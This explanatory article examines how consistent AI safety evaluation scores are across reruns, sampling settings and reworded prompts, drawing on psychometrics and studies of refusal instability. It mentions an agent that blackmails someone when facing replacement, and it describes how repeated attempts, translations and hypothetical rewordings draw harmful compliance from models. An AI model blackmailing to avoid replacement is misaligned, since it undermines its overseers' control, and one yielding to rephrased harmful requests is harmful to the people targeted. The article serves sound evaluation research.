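# Run-to-run reliability of AI safety evaluations and the limit it sets on validity

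## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to be reliable?

An AI safety evaluation is a test that developers, governments or outside researchers give to an AI model to find out whether it could cause harm or tends to do so. The result is usually a number, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused or the share of hacking tasks it completed. Reliability is the consistency of that number when someone repeats the measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, begins with a team that ranks ten models on a benchmark. A colleague repeats the exercise the next day and the top two models swap places, although the models are the same and only the prompt template, random seed and choice of annotators differ slightly. Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, has dealt with this problem in human tests since the early twentieth century,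 and AI researchers have borrowed much of its vocabulary.

### From a prompt to a score

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each sample, and a scorer that grades the answers. Two invented items, one from a refusal test and one from a test of hacking skill, illustrate these stages.

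The refusal item is a single prompt asking how to empty a stranger's bank account. The solver is one call to the model under test, a large language model (LLM). At each step, the model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and the software either takes the most likely one or draws one at random (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. With random draws, the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run (one complete attempt at one item) and half the instructions in the next. Because the reply is free text, it usually goes to a judge, a second language model that follows a written rubric. The judge marks 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. If the evaluator sends 200 such prompts once each and the judge marks 188 replies as refusals, the score is 94%.

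In the hacking item, the model gets a command line and an instruction to find a secret string hidden on a simulated server. The item's solver is an agent program that passes each command to the server and returns the output to the model, for perhaps forty turns, until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. A chance difference at turn three can lead to unrelated sequences of commands in two runs. Grading is simpler, because the scorer only checks the submitted string against the right one. If the model succeeds in three of ten runs, the item's score is 0.3, and the evaluator averages the scores of all the tasks in the set.

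### Capabilities and propensities

The hacking task belongs to a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it is trying, and the refusal prompt belongs to a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls this the most fundamental distinction in AI evaluation in its textbook. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and sets out tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, also lists capabilities (offensive hacking, evading human oversight) separately from propensities (power-seeking, colluding with other models). Ye and colleagues describe a similar division in human testing, where cognitive tests measure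 performance and personality tests measure typical behaviour.

A mixed set of results means different things in the two kinds of evaluation. In a capability evaluation, three successes in ten runs show that the model can find the secret string, at least sometimes. An evaluator may suspect that some of the seven failures came from clumsy prompting or a badly built tool, and signatories of the Code undertake to minimise this "under-elicitation". A propensity evaluation measures a rate, which a single run cannot establish. *the case for evaluating model behaviors*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives examples such as how often a model agrees with a user who is factually wrong. *PropensityBench*, a benchmark of harmful tendencies in agents, likewise defines propensity as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions if it has the power to.

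Variation between runs can be part of a model's behaviour as well as measurement error. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 harmful prompts. Model A always complies with the same five prompts and always refuses the other 95, while Model B has a 5% chance of complying with each prompt every time it is sent. Both have a compliance rate of 5%. When the evaluator reruns the test, A's score stays at exactly 5%, while B's typically moves by about two percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 100). Someone who sends B any one of these prompts twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whereas A refuses 95 of the prompts however often they are sent. More runs reduce the error, which is the evaluator's uncertainty about B's rate, but they don't reduce B's inconsistency, because that is part of its behaviour. The Code includes "lack of performance reliability"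 in its list of propensities.

The line between the two kinds is less clean than the definitions suggest. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat both as probabilities of success on an item. For a capability they use a standard formula from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

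Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a sets how steeply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. A propensity can hurt in both directions, so they multiply two such curves, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The constant A scales the peak to 1. As u goes to infinity, excess stops mattering and the formula reduces to the capability formula. One item from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. They also warn that many propensity tests partly measure capability. A model that fails to finish a harmful task may have been unwilling or unable, so they wrote deliberately easy items.

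### True score, reliability coefficient and standard error

Classical test theory starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the score the evaluator observed. T is the true score, the average the model would get over all repetitions of the measurement that count as equivalent. It is called "true" even if the test measures the wrong thing. E is the error, the difference between X and T, and by construction it averages zero over those repetitions.

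The evaluator has to decide which repetitions count as equivalent, and that choice determines what the true score describes and what counts as error. If only reruns of the same 200 prompts count, the true score is the model's refusal rate on those prompts, with that wording and that judge. If other prompts of the same sort also count, the true score describes a whole class of requests, and the chance involved in picking these 200 becomes part of the error. Stanford AIMS Lab favors the broader definition, arguing that people rarely care about these particular items on this particular day.

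Now give the test to a group of models. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up, and the reliability coefficient is the share that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between the models' scores are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. It depends on both the test and the group of models being tested.

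The standard error is the typical size of E for one model, in the units of the score. An evaluator who has run one model many times can estimate it from that model's results alone and use it to build a confidence interval. People who test humans can rarely do this, because taking an exam affects how a person does on the same exam later. They instead calculate the standard error from a group's results, by multiplying the spread of observed scores by √(1 − reliability). In Stanford AIMS Lab's worked example, a spread of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90 give a standard error of about 1.58 points.

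The same standard error can go with very different reliability coefficients. If a refusal test has a standard error of 2 percentage points for every model, its coefficient will be higher across a mixed collection of old and new models than across a handful of leading models that behave much alike.

| | Mixed group | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each score | 2 points | 2 points |
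| Standard deviation of true scores | 10 points | 1 point |
| Variance of true scores | 100 | 1 |
| Variance of error | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability coefficient | 100 / 104 = 0.96 | 1 / 5 = 0.20 |

The test has a standard error of 2 points in both columns. Its ranking is mostly right in the mixed group, but among the leading models four fifths of the variance is noise, so the ranking is close to random. Someone who only wants to know one model's refusal rate to within a few points can ignore the reliability coefficient and use the standard error.

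A reliability coefficient means little without the group of models it was calculated on, and even a high one can mislead. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark may have a high coefficient overall and still fail to separate the best models once they succeed on nearly every item. Those models' scores look steady, but the real differences between them have shrunk even faster than the error. If P is the chance of success on an item, the error variance falls in proportion to P(1 − P), while the variance from differences in ability falls roughly with the square of P(1 − P). Refusal tests on which every model scores 99% have this problem.

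### Four kinds of reliability

Psychometricians distinguish kinds of reliability by what they repeat or compare. Each kind has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Kind | What the evaluator compares | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest | Reruns of the same prompts with the same settings | Random draws; unannounced changes to the model service |
| Parallel forms | Reworded or lightly altered versions of the test | Phrasing |
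| Internal consistency | Items within one test | Choice of items |
| Agreement between raters | Two judges, or a judge and a human, on the same outputs | Grading |

Test–retest reliability is the form of reliability closest to the everyday idea of repeating a measurement. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, ties it to identical prompts and settings. If the wording changes, the comparison is between parallel forms. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Quantifying AI Psychology* that parallel forms can be made by paraphrasing the items or swapping the objects in them. They found that most of the models they tested answered consistently when a noun was changed, but that changing the logic of a question often produced inconsistent answers. The second result is ambiguous because changing the logic may produce a different question, in which case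 the two versions are not parallel forms.

Internal consistency needs only one sitting. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, compares the variance of the total score with the summed variances of the items. For M items,

α = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total score)

Alpha is high when models that refuse one request also tend to refuse the others, which spreads their totals widely. It is zero when refusing one request is unrelated to refusing another, because the variance of the totals is then just the sum of the variances for each request. A low alpha is not necessarily a fault in a safety test, since a developer may have good reason to put fraud and bomb-making in the same set even if models handle them quite differently.

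For agreement between raters, the raw percentage of matching verdicts flatters judges when nearly all the outputs are alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each mark 95% of replies as refusals and agree on 92% of them. If they marked replies at random at those rates, they would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. They agree on most of the obvious refusals but hardly ever on which replies were harmful, and the test is meant to find the harmful ones.

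Different kinds of reliability have to be measured separately. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the judge, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, marked a bank of responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on reference verdicts with no scoring error. It barely changed because it largely reflected how the criteria correlated in that bank of responses, whereas a measure of the judge's accuracy would have risen to 1.

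### Random and systematic error

All these coefficients pick up random error, which raises some scores and lowers others and shrinks as the evaluator averages more results. For example, the bank-account prompt draws a refusal in one run and instructions in the next. Systematic error pushes scores the same way every time, so more runs make the result more precise without correcting it. Some judges, for instance, favour whichever of two replies comes first. Such a judge can give the same verdict on every rerun and agree perfectly with a second judge that has the same bias. As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, it can be perfectly reliable and still wrong.

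If a judge strongly prefers whichever reply comes first, swapping the order of the replies will reverse its verdict and expose the bias. An evaluator who randomises the order in every comparison turns the bias into random error that averages out. Varying the wording of a test works the same way. When a test uses one fixed wording, the peculiarities of that wording affect every score, and rerunning the test will not reveal them. If the evaluator uses many wordings, their effects show up as variation that can be measured.

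### Validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Unreliability limits validity, but a reliable score can still be a poor guide to what its users care about. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take their definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted in a context, not of the measurement alone. They acknowledge that others disagree, including Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004), who regard validity as a property of the test itself. The standards' view is more useful for safety evaluations because people use the same score for such different purposes.

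Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of counting a model's harmful answers to high-stakes medical questions. The count is a measurement, and reading it as a sign of the model's safety in medicine is an evaluation. Calling the model trustworthy or ready for deployment is a further claim, which needs evidence that the questions cover the harms that matter in a clinic. Similarly, the 94% from the refusal test is decent evidence that the model refuses most blunt requests of this type when a user asks once. It is weak evidence that criminals could get nothing useful out of the model, since they can rephrase a request, split it into innocent-looking parts or ask again.

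Regulation uses slightly different vocabulary. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires model evaluations to have reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is close to test–retest reliability. The Code lists repeated runs under varied conditions and agreement between human annotators as ways to demonstrate internal validity, though a psychometrician would class both as reliability. External validity means how well results represent the model's behaviour outside the test, and developers can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

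## How much do results change when the same test is run again?

When an evaluator sends the same prompts to the same model a second time, some of the answers differ. Over several hundred short prompts, the average score typically moves by about a percentage point, but the verdict on a single prompt can easily change, and results on long agent tasks vary more. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software draws each word at random. The rest has less obvious causes, including rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

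### Temperature and seeds

The temperature, T, reshapes the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) before the software picks one. If token i has probability p_i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose the model has three candidates for the first word of its reply to the bank-account prompt: "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), "Sure" and "First". At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0 the formula is undefined, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

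| First word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 70% | 91% | 100% |
| "Sure" | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| "First" | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Assuming that replies that open with "Sure" or "First" go on to give instructions, the model complies 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 9% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0. Lowering the temperature therefore changes the true score as well as reducing noise. An evaluator who tests at 0 may report a perfect refusal rate for a product that runs at 1 and complies with 30% of these requests.

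The draws come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the draws are the same and the model writes the same text, while a new seed gives a fresh run.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) makes no random draws, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

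This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds the 8 to 1000 and rounds 1008 up to 1010.

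A language model's calculations contain a huge number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes requests from different users together in a batch. The batch size affects how the chip splits up each sum, and therefore how it rounds. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, it can change which one is more probable, and every later token depends on that choice. On a commercial service, the evaluator can't control this because the batch depends on other customers' traffic.

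Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that the main problem wasn't parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. After the company rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

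### Does a different reply get a different grade?

Wording Feynman's birthplace differently from one run to the next would not change the result of a refusal test. The test's reliability depends on how often differences in wording between runs turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared replies to the same prompt at different batch sizes, with the temperature at 0. In the first study, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, against 0.14% of labels on capability questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent safety changes and judged only 17 to be real. In many of the others, the scorer had mislabeled a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, safety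 labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, which didn't support the first study's suggestion that refusals were more fragile than knowledge or reasoning.

The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. On a 200-prompt refusal test, the highest rate would mean about five changed labels, and the corrected rate from the first study would mean fewer than one. Models whose text changed more with batch size also tended to have more label changes (the correlation was 0.91), which gives evaluators an easy way to find the unstable models.

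The evidence is mixed on whether labels change more often towards refusal or compliance. Across the 15 models, 159 labels moved from compliance to refusal and 81 moved the other way. In another of Kadadekar's studies, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance, though the study could not have detected a shift in the average smaller than 4.7 percentage points. The cause is clearer, and appears to be the order in which the software adds numbers. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, 22 changed again with standard software and none did with software that fixes the order of addition. All these results come from small models, and one person did the hand review.

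### Larsen's study of refusals

Most products don't run at temperature 0, so evaluators also need to know how ordinary random sampling affects refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

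Larsen counted a prompt as a flip if its replies did not all get the same label.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The study's headline figure, that 18–28% of prompts change label, comes from the last column. A prompt counts as a flip if even one reply gets a different label, such as one partial answer among 19 refusals. The figure can therefore only rise as the evaluator collects more replies, and the columns with five replies can't be compared directly with the one that has 20. By a stricter standard, under which a prompt is unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree, the range is 6.7% to 12.0%. The average flip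 rate for the four models is 24.9% when partial answers are a separate third label, 17.8% when they count as compliance, and 11.4% when they count as refusals.

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, but 5–12% of prompts still flipped. Some of these flips came from the arithmetic problem, which affected some models more than others. Llama gave five identical replies to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. Other flips came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. These rates are far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two studies counted different things. Larsen used a third label, a judge that was itself random, and five replies per prompt, any of which could disagree. Kadadekar's figure counts only the flips that remained after a person removed the scorer's mistakes.

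Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B with a larger Llama model as the judge, one randomly chosen reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies on 92.5% of prompts. An evaluator who tested each prompt once would therefore give about one prompt in thirteen a label different from the majority one. However, the 20 replies span four temperatures, and evaluators normally use one. With the temperature fixed, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because the chosen reply is one of the five that decide the majority.

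The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable by the stricter standard, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. (The category counts add up to more unstable prompts than the overall totals allow, so the exact share due to copyright is unclear.) Inconsistent responses to copyright requests are understandable, since quoting a few lines of a song is often harmless and a partial answer may be the right one. The overall instability rate is therefore a poor guide to how much results would vary on a test of requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

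Larsen worked alone, tested only plain requests without jailbreaking, and used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The study shows that refusals can be unstable in this way, but not how unstable they are in the models that regulators worry about most.

### Many flips, steady average

A flip rate of over 20% sounds as if it would make a refusal score useless, but most of the flips cancel out. If p_i is the chance that the model complies with prompt i, and chance affects each prompt separately, then the score from one pass through M prompts has a standard deviation of

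√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / M

In Larsen's data, Llama flipped on 23.6% of the 876 prompts at temperature 1, or about 207 prompts. In the worst case, the model would be equally likely to refuse or comply each time it saw one of these prompts. If its answers to the rest never changed, about 103 labels would differ between one run and the next. But roughly equal numbers would change in each direction, so the standard deviation of the score would be only 0.8 percentage points (√(207 × 0.25) / 876).

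Differences between runs don't cancel out when something shifts the results on all the prompts in the same direction. If the provider updates the model or changes its default temperature between two runs, the average can move by much more than the formula predicts, and adding prompts won't help.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that average failure rates were mostly steady but results on some individual prompts were unstable. The study tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of safety risks. For three of the four models, the average failure rate barely changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3%, where one might expect a rise. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a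 failure and which made up 6.1% of its replies. Only 1.3% of its replies were harmful in the narrow sense.

Broadwater also compared three replies per prompt with 100, all at temperature 0. In every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record with 100 replies than with three. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method and four models, concludes that testing with few samples substantially underestimates the risk. This is true of the chance of ever seeing a failure. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, an evaluator has a 3% chance of catching a failure in three replies and a 63% chance in 100. But the conclusion is wrong about the average failure rate, because three replies per prompt give a noisier estimate than 100 do, not a systematically lower one.

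Whether flips matter depends on the claim. Someone comparing how often two models refuse hacking requests needs the averages and can mostly ignore flips. They matter more when a developer claims that a model refuses a particular request, or that a patch has fixed a particular failure, because a single reply to that prompt is weak evidence. Flips also matter to anyone worried about attackers, who can ask again after a refusal. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced full compliance at least once. For half of those, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average.

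### Agents

Reruns of agent tasks have more opportunities to diverge. A refusal is often settled in the first few words, but the hacking agent described earlier makes perhaps forty moves, each dependent on the ones before. If a rerun has a 2% chance of departing from the original run at each move, only 45% of reruns will still match it after forty moves. Many of the others will reach the same result by a different route, but some will use up their budget on a dead end.

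The test environment also adds variation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR conference, lists randomness in the environment as a source of error, along with sampling, hardware and the evaluation procedure. For example, an agent that browses the live web may find that a page has changed, or a command may time out because the system is slow.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how consistent agents are. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. τ-bench has the agent deal with a simulated airline customer, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it.

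Their measure of consistent results is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04. An agent with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average, since five tosses of a coin sometimes come up all heads or nearly so.

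Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low in all the models, including the newest, and that agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than an overall reliability score that combined consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own success. Faulty answer keys don't explain the inconsistency, because dropping the flawed τ-bench tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably improve consistency.

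Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. The formula also gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that fails every task on every run, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks each time.

The researchers attribute the variation at temperature 0 to rounding, batch sizes and similar causes. Their effects are hard to separate from those of the environment, since the GAIA agents had access to the live web and the τ-bench agents had to respond to a simulated customer. That explanation also can't apply to the models that kept their default settings, where ordinary sampling may account for much of the variation. Neither benchmark is a safety test, so the study shows how agents behave in general and can't be used to estimate the error in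 a test of hacking skill, for example.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, describes an earlier version of this work with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The later version adds newer models and corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation, so its consistency results should take precedence. The comment also points out that an agent that always fails the same tasks, like Model A in the earlier example, is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, like Model B.

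The same results can also support different claims about danger. An agent that succeeds on a task 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. The 99.8% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can fail undetected and try again, but the 70% single-run rate matters more if one failed attempt would set off an alarm.

Agent benchmarks also have fewer items, so averaging removes less of the variation between runs. If an agent had an even chance of success on half of the 26 τ-bench tasks and always got the same result on each of the others, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With the same mix of items, a set of 800 prompts would have a standard deviation of 1.25 points. Two evaluators who each run the 26 tasks once could easily see the same agent complete 11 tasks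 (42%) and 15 tasks (58%).

### When there is no temperature setting

Evaluators increasingly can't control the temperature. Users can't set it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who had to accept the providers' defaults. A default isn't necessarily worse for a propensity evaluation, because if ordinary users get the same one, it produces the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. But the evaluator can no longer reduce the randomness, so has to measure it by running the test several times.

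Evaluators still control most other parts of the test. They can fix the exact model version, the instructions, the tools, the limits on time and tokens, and any setting for how long the model reasons. In an agent test, they can start each run from the same copy of the server and use saved web pages instead of live ones. They can also set the judge's temperature, even if they can't set the model's.

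An evaluator who tests one model on Monday and another on Friday can't separate the difference between the models from whatever changed during the week. Alternating between the models spreads the effects of server load and outages over both. Repeating a small set of prompts every day can help reveal an unannounced update, which would otherwise look like random variation.

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove the batch effect. The serving program vLLM has a setting for this, which Kadadekar used, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, another serving program. Removing the batch effect helps evaluators find out why a result changed, because if the output still differs when the prompts, settings and software are the same, something else in the test must have changed.

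Identical output doesn't make the score more accurate. Suppose a model complies with the bank-account prompt 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. With a fixed seed and deterministic software, an evaluator could send the prompt 1,000 times and get the same refusal every time. Only new seeds would produce the other replies. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and software that the deployed product will use, since results from a specially stabilised system may not carry over to it.

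## How much do results change when the prompt is reworded?

A refusal test uses one of many possible wordings for each request. In studies that directly compare rewording a prompt with rerunning it, rewording changes more verdicts. When the evaluator rewords each prompt separately, many of the changes cancel out and the average score often moves by only a few percentage points. A change to text that all the prompts share, such as the instructions at the top, can move the average by ten points or more.

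### Format, paraphrase and scenario

| Change | Example | Is it still the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Question:" becomes "QUESTION -" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "How do I empty a stranger's bank account?" becomes "What's the way to clear out the account of someone I don't know?" | Yes, if the request and the form of the answer stay the same |
| Scenario detail | An agent's instructions now say that it will lose its job if it fails | Only if the evaluator's claim covers both situations |

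Paraphrases are the hardest to classify. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts two prompts as versions of one measurement only if they keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists ways a paraphrase can fail, such as asking for a list instead of one example, naming a specific product instead of a general type, or asking why something is dangerous instead of how to do it. The last matters most in refusal tests, because a model can consistently explain why something is dangerous while refusing to explain how to do it.

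*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the wording of a judge's instructions, treating any full rephrasing as a new instrument. This makes sense for a judge, which works from one fixed prompt, but less so for a refusal test, because users phrase requests in their own ways and the evaluator usually wants a score that covers all those phrasings.

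Altering a scenario changes the situation as well as the words. If an agent blackmails someone when it faces replacement and behaves well otherwise, both results are correct for their scenarios. The difference becomes measurement error only when someone uses one scenario to support a general claim about the agent's behaviour.

### Early studies and the scoring problem

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitalization, colons, spacing and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to layout.

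Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using well over 100 paraphrases of the instructions for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced largely opposite rankings of the models.

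Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which allowed answer the model gave the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, and compared rigid scoring with a judge that looked for the right meaning. Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers.

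Individual answers were less steady than the averages. Human graders in the same study gave all 12 versions the same verdict on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science problems.

### Newer models on capability tests

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model lost on the worst version in each group, compared with the original prompts.

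| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other word-level damage | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Padding with quotation marks or blank lines | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures exaggerate the typical change because each is based on the worst version. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may not apply to normal use. Still, a 5.7-point loss from paraphrasing shows that the problem persisted after the models of 2023.

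Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for over 25% of the variance in the commercial models' results and about half of it in most open-weight models. These figures measure variance in whether individual answers are right or wrong, not in the average score. If a model scored exactly 90% on every version but missed different questions each time, prompt changes could account for nearly 100% of its variance. The figures are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from variation between runs.

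Hardy and Kim (2026) report a much smaller figure in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. On its own, prompting strategy explained 2% of the variation in the squared error, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%, so the data can't show whether the effect is small. The particular combination of model, prompt and transcript explained another 14%, so a prompt could help one model on one lesson and hurt another model on a different lesson. The study measured errors in rating teachers, so it is weak evidence that wording matters little in a refusal test.

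### Rewording harmful requests

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) points out that testing refusals with a single prompt assumes a small change in phrasing would not alter the result. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They used five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered every version at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and its verdicts on harmful compliance agreed well with a human's (a kappa of 0.86).

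The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer. The second column is the simple average of the five versions' rates.

| Model | Original | Mean of five versions | Worst single version | At least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
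| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

The "underestimate" in the title refers to the last column, which can only rise as the evaluator adds versions. The original wording gave a higher rate than the mean for three of the five models. Part of that gap may come from requests that lost their harmful meaning, since the indirect questions kept the original intent only 82% of the time, according to the judge.

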